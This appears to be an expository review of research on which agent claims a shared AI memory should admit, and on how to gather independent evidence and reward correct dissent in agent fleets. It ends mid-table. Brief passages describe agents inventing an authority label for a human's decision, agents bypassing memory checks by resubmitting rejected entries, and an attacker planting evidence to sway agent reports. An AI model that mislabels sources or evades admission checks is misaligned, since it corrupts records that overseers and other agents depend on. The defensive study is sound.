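Suppose an entry in the shared knowledge base says to replace the valve, and an agent proposes that recalibrating the sensor is the correct fix. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four responses. The system can admit the claim to the knowledge base, where every agent can read it. The other three responses leave the knowledge base unchanged. The system can ask for more evidence, such as another inspection, keep the claim private to the agent that made it, or abstain, which suits a dispute that the available evidence can't settle.

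A claim should be more than probably true before the system admits it, because a weak official entry can do more harm than no entry, and agents that defer to it won't reveal the mistake.

### Copies that look like agreement

Counting the agents that support a claim is an unreliable test because they may be copying one another. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, point out that five agents repeating a claim may have made five discoveries or copied one outdated note. Their reports would outweigh the maintenance fleet's entry only if they came from independent observations.

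One remedy is to group claims by origin and count the groups. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, do this when an agent reads from the store, but the same count could guide what goes in. Their system estimates which memories draw on the same evidence, then calculates

effective number of sources = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

where *pⱼ* is the share of source *j*. The shares depend on how clearly each source is present, not on how many memories repeat it. Three equally clear sources count as three even if one of them has eight copies. If the evidence looks thin, the system can search again or trace a memory back to its parent.

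In tests where copies of a wrong claim outnumbered the evidence for the right one, this method found the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 34% for majority voting. Lin and colleagues made the copies by paraphrasing and summarizing, and recorded the links between them. Real knowledge bases often lack such links, but the method still found the right answer 63% of the time when the grouping step did not use them.

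Sending doubtful claims to people is safer but takes a lot of their time. Qi and colleagues tested several policies on 120 candidate memories from their own project's records:

| Policy | Admitted entries that people judged unsafe | Good entries admitted directly | Candidates sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct sources and check the claim's scope | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| GovMem, which also estimates dependence and looks for counterevidence | 3% | 45% | 69% |
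| Send every candidate without independent support to people | 3% | 88% | 49% |

The simple rule in the last row did as well as GovMem on safety and needed fewer reviews. Even so, if each of the ten thousand weekly investigations by Microsoft's agent proposed one entry, people would have to review about 4,900 entries a week, but engineers could manage only 50.

Automatic admission did much worse on public records of coding agents. Qi and colleagues picked 133 high-impact candidates, including 11 that had passed an automated verification check, and human reviewers found none safe to admit automatically. The apparent verification was often just standard output from testing software, or an agent's account of its own debugging. The sample deliberately included suspicious cases, so it doesn't show how often ordinary candidates are safe. The two reviewers agreed on only 59% of labels at first,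 but they never both wanted to admit the same candidate.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to find out what happens after a false claim enters a shared knowledge base. In its live version, six agents share one knowledge base for six rounds. Some receive source documents, and all can propose claims and read those already admitted. A separate model, the consumer, then answers a question using only the knowledge base. In one scenario, two agents receive conflicting reports about who heads a county board, and an official record confirms one of them two rounds later. All the facts are fictional, so no model can know them from training, and the researchers know which documents are copies.

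The teams ran on Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5, with 100 scenarios per model. The ranges below show the spread across the four models. The last column covers only scenarios that contained a true answer.

| Admission policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Consumer gave a false answer | Consumer gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
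| Majority vote of cited sources | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| A language model decides | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Require two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Require an official type of source | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The source-type gate in the last row, which admits a claim only if it has recent, uncontradicted support from an official kind of document, was clearly the best compromise. Under the other policies that still let the consumer answer most questions correctly, it gave false answers 22–47% of the time. When Claude judged its own team's claims, the consumer gave false answers slightly less often, 19% of the time, but it gave the true answer only 40% of the time.

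Requiring two independent sources blocked true claims more often than false ones, and this rule admitted no claims in the 60 basic scenarios. Majority voting instead admitted false claims, because agents tended to cite documents that supported their claims and leave out those that didn't.

Two published memory tools also failed to keep falsehoods out. Mem0, which merges duplicates, merged 86% of the claims admitted from Llama agents into existing entries, but these were mostly false claims merged into entries that were already false. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and existing entries. It rejected at most 18% of false claims, since they usually matched the documents they cited. On a similar task, *MemTxn* (2026) reports accepting all 60 updates that their sources supported and rejecting all 179 that they didn't, but notes that this doesn't establish whether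 an update is true.

When the store held one false entry and no true entry to contradict it, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 97–99% of cases. That rate mostly reflects its instructions to use only the shared entries. A maintenance agent that could also read a gauge might do better, though a strict grounding reward would restrict it in much the same way.

### Rewording, labels and perfect lineage

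Li and colleagues also gave one agent two documents containing the same claim, and varied whether the second was a copy of the first. The table shows how often three policies admitted the claim when it was false and when it was true. The last policy used the researchers' record of which documents were copies, which no real system would have.

| Second document | Two independent sources (false / true) | Source-type gate (false / true) | Perfect lineage (false / true) |
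|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Reworded copy | 72% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Independent and labelled official | 90% / 100% | 95% / 100% | 95% / 90% |

False claims got past the rule that looked for similar text once they were reworded. A version that compared meaning admitted only 10% of them. Comparing meaning would be risky for conflict reports, however, because genuine reports from 50 machines might all read "the sensor, not the valve" and be mistaken for copies. The system would need to tell them apart by machine and inspection record.

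Perfect lineage stopped every copy but still let in false claims that had independent support. Two separate sources can both be wrong, so lineage can show how much evidence supports a claim but not whether the claim is true.

The source-type gate depends on accurate labels. When Li and colleagues labelled the reworded copy of a false claim as an official record, the gate let it through, and the consumer's rate of false answers rose from 0% to 70%.

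Agents can create such labels by accident. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes finding that an agent's reasoning attributed to him a decision he hadn't made and didn't want. An earlier agent had written it into the shared documents. Ward reports that this has happened several times, and that later agents don't question a decision with his name on it. An operator can reduce this risk by having the software, never the agent that writes the entry, assign the source type from a signed document or an approval record.

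Lineage has the same weakness if agents report it themselves. The benchmark told agents to name any shared entry behind a claim, but Qwen agents named none for their 78 claims in the basic scenarios. The software's log of what each agent read is more dependable, although it shows only what an agent could have copied.

### How much write-back added

Write-back did less damage in the benchmark than the cascade models might suggest. Li and colleagues reran the 60 basic scenarios under the policy of admitting everything, but stopped agents from reading the shared store. The Claude agents' output fell from 8.3 claims per scenario to 2.2, so about three-quarters of their original claims came after reading the store. Yet false entries fell only from 28 to 27 with Claude and stayed at 33 with Qwen. The consumer's rate of false answers fell slightly, from 27% to 23% with Claude and from 30% to 25%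 with Qwen.

Nearly all the false entries therefore came from bad source documents, and the agents' repetition mostly added agreement with those entries. So operators have good reason to check incoming documents and readings before putting much effort into detecting repetition.

However, the experiment left little room for write-back to have a larger effect. The policy admitted each claim the first time an agent made it, so repetition couldn't help a false claim get in. Repetition might help under a policy that counts supporters, but Li and colleagues did not test one. The agents also received their documents regardless of what the store contained, whereas a maintenance agent that trusts an entry may never inspect its machine. The cascade models are mostly about this kind of loss of local evidence.

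Repetition may matter more for how long a falsehood lasts. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a loop in which honest agents accept a false claim, remember it and republish it, so it can survive after the agents that invented it have left. The benchmark couldn't measure this because none of its policies withdrew entries.

The effect also depends on how a system turns conversations into memories. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents argue for a wrong answer. They then asked a model the question, either immediately or later with only a summary of the discussion. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its right answers when asked immediately and 3% when it worked from the summary. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 62% when asked immediately and 85% with the summary, so summarizing made its false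 memory stronger. An operator should test its own summarizer with planted errors before letting it write entries.

Training a model to resist false claims can make it reject true ones. Xu and colleagues trained Llama only on examples of resisting a group, and it then abandoned 39% of its right answers when the group was also right. Adding examples of accepting good advice cut this to 1%, while the model still resisted false claims nearly as well. A model that decides what enters the shared knowledge base would likewise need training on both kinds of examples.

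### Rival claims and old entries

Storing a true claim beside a false one gives agents a chance to notice the conflict. In the benchmark, when there was one true entry and one false entry, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. Qwen mentioned the false answer 60% of the time and Claude 16%. In all these cases an official document had confirmed the true claim, which probably helped. With three or more false entries against one true one, the share of purely false answers rose to 42%, though this rests on only 24 cases.

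Storing both the old and new versions of a fact can lead models to wrong answers if nothing shows which is current. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested models on 468 questions about facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist now rides for. It compared two stores that always returned the same current statement first, but one also returned outdated versions below it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 98% of questions correctly without the outdated versions and 33% with them. GLM-4.6 fell from 98% to 68%. When every statement showed its year, Qwen scored 98% with either store.

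An operator can keep a rival or outdated claim in the knowledge base if agents see its status and date. The date must show when the claim was true, not when someone last edited the text, because Hu and Ramachandran found that a newer date on an outdated note misled the larger models they tested.

Search must also take an entry's status into account. Graphiti, a memory system that Murshed tested, marks old facts as invalid, but its default search doesn't use those marks. Using them raised a reader's accuracy from 59% to 89%.

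Another option is to remove old versions before agents search. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), this cut outdated answers about software changes from 15–40% to 0–3% when the model had to answer. But when Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a method in which a model edits or deletes related memories whenever a new fact arrives, the version using the smaller of two models also deleted unrelated facts. For 13% of the facts tested, a search then found no version at all. Hiding an entry from search while keeping it in an archive avoids this loss.

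Agents won't reliably check old entries. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six inherited notes and let them look up the sources of two. One note warned against a tempting price discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. Agents looked up that note's source in about one episode in five, and about three-quarters of their decisions followed the outdated warning. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the two lookups with a lookup of that note's source, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

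The agents accepted the correction once they saw it, so the problem was how they chose which notes to check. Showing the date of each note's latest source record didn't help. Adding one sentence telling agents to favor checking notes that state a limit on an option they are considering raised the number of up-to-date decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. This instruction may work less well when the outdated warning isn't about the most tempting option, as it was here. An expiry date is more dependable because the system can then schedule the check itself.

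### Undoing an entry

Withdrawing a false entry doesn't undo the summaries and repairs that agents have already based on it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from databases and holds each proposed memory as provisional until it passes a series of checks. The memory must come with enough confidence or a highly trusted source, be within its period of validity, and not depend on anything that the system has withdrawn or is withdrawing. If it conflicts with an existing entry, the more authoritative source takes precedence, and a person decides if the two sources are equally authoritative. Agents can't take irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, while certain memories are still provisional.

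If an entry later proves false, the system traces what was derived from it. It withdraws conclusions that depended on the entry and sets summaries aside to be rebuilt. It also lists the actions that followed and marks the reversible ones for correction. In a test with 24 refund cases, *MemTX* was the only one of nine methods that led to no wrong refunds with any of the five models. In a broader test, removing the tracing step lowered task success by about 11 percentage points.

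The rollback reaches only the copies that the system has tracked. In one set of harder tests, agents retyped private material into a shared summary without naming its source, and all nine methods failed every case. Agents could also get around the checks by retrying. If the system rejected an outdated memory because it arrived after a newer one, an agent could submit it again, and the system would not detect that it was late.

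### An admission decision for the maintenance fleet

Suppose the entry says to replace the valve, and five notes waiting for admission say to recalibrate the sensor. One of the notes is labeled "manufacturer's guidance". If all five were independent observations, the entry would be only 12% likely to be right, and the system might overwrite the entry immediately.

The logs, however, show that two of the agents had read the first note before writing their own, and that neither had inspected its machine. One of these two notes has the official label, but no document from the manufacturer supports the label. The system removes it and groups the two notes with the first, which leaves three independent observations in total.

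The system then has to find out how many agents inspected their machines. If ten did and the other seven agreed with the entry, the odds are about 267 to 1 that the entry is right, and the system should leave it alone. If these three inspections are the only ones so far, the entry is 41% likely to be right.

An agent that had to act now should recalibrate the sensor. But a 59% chance of being right is too low for an entry that 200 agents will follow, and a technician can run a test that is right 95% of the time. If the repairs can wait and every agent follows the entry, the choices compare as follows:

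| Decision | Average wrong repairs, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Keep the valve entry | 117 |
| Admit the sensor claim now | 83 |
| Ask for the technician's test and follow the result | 10 |

The system should therefore request evidence. If the test supports the entry's claim about the valve, the entry is 93% likely to be right and stays. The three contrary observations remain attached to it as conflict reports, so the next one adds to them.

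If the test supports the sensor, the new claim is 96% likely to be right, and the system adds it to the knowledge base. The new entry records the three inspections, the test, the date and the machine model. The system archives the valve entry with the date it was replaced. With a 5% chance each month that the right repair switches, the new entry will be 88% reliable after two months and no better than a single observation after eight, so the operator might schedule another test at two months. If the repair logs record which entry each agent followed, the operator can also find every machine whose valve was replaced following the old entry and send an agent back to it.

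## Collecting local evidence before agents see the shared answer

An operator can weigh the evidence against an entry only if agents report it. Groups of people and groups of language models tend to discuss what every member already knows and leave out what only one has seen.

### Groups that have the answer and miss it

Psychologists study this with the *hidden-profile task*, in which a group's members together hold enough facts to find the best option, but the facts they all share favor a worse one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two each had four good and four bad. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read all of A's bad points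 but only two of the good ones, and each member got a different two. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though they could have assembled the full profile by talking and the experimenters had warned them that others might know things they didn't.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons: people mostly bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. For example, if each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that three-person groups focused on shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

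Anthropic's experiment with groups of four agents was also a hidden-profile task. The agents made choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy, with 400 episodes per model. Only the Mythos 5 groups usually chose correctly, and the other models' groups did worse than a coin toss. As in human groups, members either never shared what only they knew or didn't press it once a consensus had formed.

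HiddenBench, a benchmark first released in 2025, has 65 such tasks. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports tests of 15 models on the benchmark, in which groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate a town. One knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so an agent can't always tell that its own fact matters.

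The two studies had different results on whether better models solve the problem. Anthropic found that group performance rose with the model's intelligence, but it tested only its own models. Across the four model families in HiddenBench, neither model size nor individual accuracy reliably predicted group performance.

### Changing the procedure

Li and colleagues tried several changes on 18 of the tasks:

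| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| One agent summarizes the discussion every round | 24% | 71% |
| Agents exchange facts for two rounds, then vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent's first message includes all its facts | 93% | 98% |

In the third procedure, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainties. The last row shows that the models could use the facts once they had them, and that the main problem was getting the facts into the discussion.

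Asking agents to share their facts was less effective than making sharing part of the procedure. On three tasks where GPT-4.1 groups were normally right 23% of the time, telling the agents to share everything raised accuracy to 47%, still well below the 73% for agents that had all the facts from the start. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Telling one agent to argue against the others raised accuracy from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 groups but lowered it from 89% to 31% for Gemini-2.5-Flash groups. An agent told to dissent adds no evidence and can disrupt a group that was already sharing well.

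*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses software to choose which agent speaks next and what to ask for, such as a fact that nobody has mentioned. When the software followed simple fixed rules, groups averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns. Agents that had all the facts but no discussion averaged about 70%. The reported scores suggest that the methods weren't all tested on exactly the same tasks, though that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Accuracy fell most when the software no longer called on agents who had said little. The method takes a lot of computation because the software tries out every possible next step before choosing one.

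Maintenance agents don't need a structured discussion, because each observation bears on the same question by itself and software can count the observations. Such a discussion is more useful when separate facts have to be combined, as with the river and the dam.

### Recording the observation first

An operator can make each agent write down what it observes before it reads the entry. The software blocks the search until the agent has saved its observation, and doesn't let the agent change the observation afterwards. Evidence from human groups gives this some support. According to *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

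The main drawback is the extra work of the inspection, which an agent might otherwise skip. The operator may also have to change how the knowledge base works, because an agent that starts with a summary of past findings in its prompt, as Microsoft's does, may have seen the answer before it inspects anything. When an agent needs the knowledge base to know how to inspect a machine, the operator can split the entry and show the inspection instructions first and the recommended repair later.

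Discussion can override the answers agents recorded privately. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, gave logic puzzles to groups of three agents built on small models, and each agent submitted an answer alone before the discussion. The agents still followed majorities more than people did in similar chats, and were less likely to bring up a choice that only one of them had made. When one agent in a group started with the right answer, the group finished below that agent's initial score in 46% to 51% of runs. People did no better on this measure. Showing everyone the initial answers helped a little.

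Tak and colleagues also let agents say how urgently they wanted to speak, and the agents that were wrong asked more urgently than those that were right. An operator should therefore collect every observation, not just the ones agents think are important. If the agents will discuss a case, each should first vote on what it observed, not on which repair to carry out, and the operator should keep the count from that vote.

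### Fifteen reports on one entry

Suppose 15 of the 200 maintenance agents inspect their machines and record their observations before they see the entry. They then carry out the entry's repair even if their observation disagrees with it, since one observation isn't enough to justify an override. The software files a conflict report for each observation that disagrees with the entry and also counts the ones that agree. The other 185 agents wait for the result.

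By the log-odds rule, the operator should overturn the entry if contrary reports lead by at least three, which with 15 reports means nine or more. If the entry is right, this happens by chance 1.5% of the time. If it is wrong, the contrary reports fall short of nine 13.1% of the time. The error rate is therefore

0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.131 = 0.027

or about 2.7%, compared with 10% for following the entry without any reports. A majority vote of the 15 observations that ignored the entry would be wrong 5% of the time. With the same rule, five reports would give an error rate of 7.5%, and 25 reports would give 1%.

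The operator often needs fewer than 15 inspections. Once seven observations agree with the entry, nine can no longer contradict it, so the inspections can stop. If the entry is right, this takes about ten inspections on average. If every hour of downtime is expensive, the operator may prefer not to wait, and instead let all 200 agents follow the entry and send some back later.

### When the reports share errors

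The 2.7% depends on the observations being independent. Suppose instead that some faults have more misleading symptoms than others, so the agents' error rate varies from fault to fault around an average of 30%. The errors are then correlated. The figures below assume that the error rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for a quantity between 0 and 1:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Error rate if a lead of three overturns the entry | Best lead to require | Error rate with that lead |
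|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 3 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 5 | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 10.4% | 7 | 6.8% |
| 0.3 | 20.0% | 15 | 9.0% |

At a correlation of 0.1, an operator who treats the reports as independent does slightly worse than one who ignores them. At 0.3, that operator's error rate is twice that of relying on the entry alone, and even the best rule overturns the entry only if all 15 reports contradict it. That rule requires contradicting reports to outnumber supporting ones by about 2.6 × (1 + 14ρ), rounded up to the next odd number, where ρ is the correlation. The formula multiplies the entry's weight by 1 + 14ρ, the same factor by which correlation reduces the effective number of opinions in the 15 reports.

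If a technician's test is right 95% of the time, one test is more accurate than all 15 reports when ρ is 0.1.

The error rate also depends on how the agents' errors are correlated. Suppose the agents usually err independently, but one time in ten they all read the symptom the same way, rightly or wrongly. The correlation is again 0.1, but a lead of three now gives an error rate of 5.4%. The operator can reduce this to 3.5% by keeping the entry when all 15 reports contradict it. Independent agents would almost never be unanimous, even about a wrong entry, so unanimity suggests that they share a misreading.

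### Keeping the entry from a few agents

Another way to get independent evidence is to have some agents work without seeing the entry. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2002) studied a planner who forces some people, whom he called "guinea pigs", to decide early, before they can copy anyone. He also used his model to explain some product promotions as a firm's attempt to overcome herding.

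People in these economic models see only one another's actions, so guinea pigs must act on their own evidence to reveal it. This makes them less accurate. In a fleet, agents can report an observation without acting on it, which costs less:

| What the first 15 agents do | Wrong repairs among the 15 | Wrong repairs among the other 185 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the entry and report nothing | 1.5 | 18.5 | 20 |
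| Act on their own observations, without the entry | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Report their observations, then follow the entry | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

These are averages for independent observations. Withholding the entry adds three wrong repairs, so an operator needs a reason to do it, such as checking the other agents' reports. If agents without the entry contradict it 60% of the time, and agents that expect to read it contradict it only 30% of the time on similar machines, the second group's reports probably aren't independent of the entry.

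The group that acts without the entry can be small. In the example, the total number of wrong repairs is lowest when about 20 of 200 agents are in this group. In a fleet of 2,000, the best number is only a little over 40. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, similarly found that the best number grows with the logarithm of the size of the whole population.

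In Peres and colleagues' model, the independent agents are placed at random in a sequence of decisions, and nobody knows which ones they are. The best chance for agent *t* to act independently is *c*/*t*, where *c* is a constant. For observations that are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a *c* of about 24, so the thousandth agent would act independently about 2.4% of the time. If the chance fell much faster, the independent agents would eventually run out and a wrong cascade could last forever. If it fell more slowly, the independent agents would themselves make too many mistakes. They assume that the right answer never changes, so an operator whose equipment does change should keep a steady share of agents independent.

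An operator also has more control over agents than a planner has over people. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of unbounded signals, a planner can make learning efficient by dictating how each person uses their evidence, but not if the planner can only choose what to disclose and pay people from a finite budget. An operator can impose such a rule through the software that runs the agents, for instance by hiding the knowledge base entry.

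### Ways the reports can mislead

Even when the entry is hidden, an agent may guess its contents because it learned the usual repair in training or because the ticket mentions it. Suppose 30% of agents record the answer they expect the entry to contain, whatever they observe. The rule for 15 reports would then catch only 28% of wrong entries instead of 87%, and the error rate would rise from 2.7% to 7.3%.

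The operator can test whether agents record what they observe by giving them planted evidence against the usual repair and comparing their records with it. Having software copy the raw sensor reading into the report also helps, because the agent then supplies only the interpretation.

Even when agents report honestly, about four in five conflict reports in the example are false alarms, so engineers who investigated each one separately would soon learn to ignore them. An alert that goes off only when nine of 15 reports contradict the entry would be correct 86% of the time. The operator should decide in advance what an alert does, such as pausing further repairs and requesting a technician's test, because alerts with no planned response may also pile up.

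Withholding an entry is dangerous if it contains a safety warning. An agent can make useful observations without knowing the recommended repair, but it can cause an accident if it doesn't know to release the pressure before opening a valve. Every agent should therefore see warnings and limits from the start, along with any rules that local evidence can't test, such as a bank's rule that agents must cancel a lost card. If a wrong repair could do serious or irreversible harm, every agent should record its observations first and then read the whole entry before acting.

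Finally, an attacker can plant false evidence for agents to report. If an attacker controls what agents see on three of the 15 machines, the chance of overturning a correct entry rises from 1.5% to 12%, and with five machines it rises to 35%. An attacker can also protect a wrong entry. If three machines show false support for it, the operator catches the error only 49% of the time.

Choosing the 15 machines at random makes this much harder. If the attacker controls three of the 200 machines, there is a 79% chance that none of them is in the sample. If agents volunteer reports instead, all three can report. The operator can also respond to nine contrary reports by ordering a technician's test and leaving the entry in place until the result arrives. An attacker who planted the evidence could then delay repairs, but would also have to defeat the test to change what the fleet does.

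## Rewarding dissent that turns out to be right

An agent that earns reward only for correct repairs has little reason to inspect its machine or file a conflict report. Several researchers have proposed rewarding agents for knowing something the rest of the group has missed. Their proposed rules differ in what they lead agents to focus on and how easily agents can exploit them.

### Why equal pay narrows attention

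Mann and Helbing (2017), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, modeled a large group that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome is the sign of a weighted sum of *n* independent factors, each +1 or −1. Each agent can watch only one factor and votes according to its sign. The majority vote is the group's prediction. Once the outcome is known, agents imitate others who earned more.

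Suppose four factors determine the right answer, with weights 3, 2, 1 and 1. The first factor alone gives the right answer 87.5% of the time, and each of the others 62.5%. If every correct vote earns the same reward, all the agents end up watching the first factor. The group is then wrong in the one case in eight where the other three all point the other way. A rule that rewards only agents who are right when most are wrong would encourage agents to watch those three. Once the share of agents watching each factor was proportional to its weight, the group would always be right.

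Mann and Helbing compared three payment rules and an even spread of agents across factors. In the table, *z* is the share of agents who vote the same way, and the accuracy for equal pay comes from applying the model's formula.

| Rule | Pay for a correct vote | What agents watch | Group accuracy with 10,000 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 1 | Almost all watch the most important factor | About 51% |
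| Market pay | 1/*z* | The top 10% of factors | About 65% |
| Minority pay | 1 if *z* is below one half, otherwise 0 | All factors, in proportion to their weight | Close to 100% |
| Even spread, no choice | None | All factors equally | About 80% |

Market pay divides a fixed sum among everyone who was right, so a correct vote earns more when it is unpopular. But with 10,000 factors, a vote based on a minor one is right only slightly more than half the time, and the higher pay doesn't make up for that. Agents therefore ignore thousands of factors that together matter a great deal.

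Under minority rewards, an agent can be rewarded only when the majority is wrong. A factor watched by fewer agents than its weight warrants tends to indicate the right answer in those cases, so agents switch to it. Mann and Helbing found that changing the cutoff for a minority from one half to 40% or 60% made the group less accurate.

These results assume that the truth eventually becomes known, that each agent watches one factor and reads it correctly, and that agents copy whoever earns more. The main results also assume that the factors are uncorrelated. Near-perfect accuracy requires many more agents than factors, although minority pay still beat the other rules with up to ten times as many factors as agents.

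A shared knowledge base entry is like the most important factor in the model, since it is the best single source and equal rewards lead every agent to it. But a wrong vote in the model does no harm if the majority is right, while a wrong repair leaves a machine broken.

### Paying for the difference an agent makes

Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, build on a rule called feedback, which they and Long Wang published in 2025. With each answer written as +1 or −1, the rule is

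pay = agent's opinion × (outcome − group's prediction)

Agents earn nothing when the group is right. When the group is wrong, each agent who was right earns 2 and each agent who was wrong loses 2. Agents who imitated higher earners under this rule formed groups that were almost always right, as long as the outcome depended on a weighted sum of factors. For a single agent in a large group, feedback gives the same incentive as minority pay, but four times as strong.

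Some faults depend on a combination of readings. For example, recalibration might be the right repair only if exactly one of pressure and temperature is high. If each agent sees one reading, Wang and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make a single vote solve such problems. They instead have agents vote in groups, then combine the groups' verdicts in a second vote. An agent gets feedback pay only if its opinion could have changed its group's verdict. With 101 groups, this method reached 92% to 97% accuracy on four problems with two factors.

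Harder problems needed more layers of voting. With six factors and about 10,000 agents, the best accuracy was 57% with two layers, 87% with three and 90% with four. But agents earn rewards less often with each added layer, so they learn more slowly.

A more general approach is to reward each agent with the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. A simulation in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compared this with giving every agent the group's whole score. Both methods led to the best outcome, but the shared score took 1,250 simulated weeks in one version and 6,500 in another, about five times and over 30 times as long as the first method. Paying people for the group's performance reduced herding in studies by Hung and Plott and by Bazazi and colleagues, but when a large group shares a reward, each agent's reward depends mostly on what the others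 do.

Rewarding an agent for the difference it makes also gives a weak training signal in the maintenance fleet. If it takes nine contrary reports out of 15 to overturn the entry, one report decides the outcome only when exactly eight of the other 14 are contrary, which happens about 3% of the time. When that happens, the other 185 repairs depend on that report. Compared with always supporting the entry, reporting honestly adds an average of about half a correct repair per report. That is a large benefit, but an agent in training would almost always receive a reward of zero.

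### Paying less for popular choices

When agents act in sequence, a reward rule can cancel the advantage of copying. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (Mann, 2022) divides the reward for a correct choice by *q*/(1 − *q*) for each earlier agent that chose the same option, where *q* is the accuracy of an agent's own evidence. If *q* = 0.7, the first agent to choose the right repair earns 1, the second 0.43 and the third 0.18. A copied choice is more likely to be correct but earns less, and the two effects balance exactly. Each agent then follows its own evidence, and the majority is as accurate as if no agent had seen another's choice.

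The discount doesn't have to be exact. Mann found that a wide range of discounts beat equal rewards, except on very hard questions, though a discount that was too strong did worse. Giving larger rewards for popular choices greatly reduced group accuracy. In a fleet of 200, however, once ten agents have chosen a repair, the next to choose it can earn only about 0.0002, so an operator would have to restart the count in small groups.

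Mann's rule also assumes that both answers start out equally likely. The reward for following the 90% entry would have to start at one ninth of the reward for overriding it. All 200 agents would then act on their own observations and together make 60 wrong repairs on average, so a rule like this suits reports better than repairs.

Mann warns that if the reward doesn't depend on accuracy, agents will simply look for unusual opinions. Ivanik and Lukyanov (2025), in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, studied a premium for less popular actions that agents receive whether or not they are right. This premium can still help, because information is worth most to an undecided agent. When the evidence favors the popular action, a premium for the other one brings the agent closer to being undecided, so it has more reason to pay for information.

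In one of their examples, each signal is right two-thirds of the time and carries a fee of 5% of the reward for a correct action. With little or no premium, agents buy one signal in total and settle on the wrong belief a third of the time. With a premium of about three quarters of the reward, they buy 10.6 signals on average and settle on the wrong belief 1 time in 17. Above about 0.88 times the reward, they start acting against their own beliefs without learning anything more. By their formula, if the premium is twice the reward, the group's belief favors the right answer 94% of the time, but only 69% of actions are correct.

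How the operator measures popularity also matters. In another example, the latest action counts for 80% of the popularity score. The first agent acquires information, but no later agent does. They alternate between the two actions forever to collect the premium. If popularity were measured over the whole history, agents would eventually learn the truth. A bonus based on a chart of recent repairs could therefore produce a lot of disagreement but almost no evidence.

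Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, worked out how far agents should lean against the popular choice to help everyone, including those who act later. In their opening example, a professor and then a student each choose between two kinds of research. If the professor is self-interested, the professor's own evidence can't change the choice when the second kind has less than a one-third chance of being right. That limit falls to one fifth if the professor cares only about the student's success, because the student learns more from an unexpected choice. Some cascades are still worthwhile under the best policy. In the full model, the more likely one answer looks, the more agents should lean against it. This holds for most standard continuous signals, but not for a two-valued observation like the maintenance agents'.

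One proposed payment rule penalizes agents for copying and rewards them when the next agent copies them, much as academia rewards authors for citations. The rule works because the next agent's own evidence affects whether it copies. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* describes a related model in which diverse opinions can last if agents benefit from being listened to and listeners prefer original views. But if every agent follows the knowledge base, an agent whose claim gets into it will be copied whether or not the claim is true.

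### When nobody learns the right answer

*Peer prediction* rewards agents according to how their reports compare with other agents' reports, so it can be used when the right answer is unknown. Suppose a fleet handles many faults with the same two possible repairs, and half the entries recommend each one. Each agent reports which repair its inspection favors. The simplest rule gives an agent a reward of 1 if another agent working on the same fault gives the same answer. A second rule divides that reward by how common the answer is, and a third instead subtracts the rate at which answers to different faults match by chance.

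| What all the agents do | Pay for matching | Divided by frequency | Minus chance matches |
|---|---|---|---|
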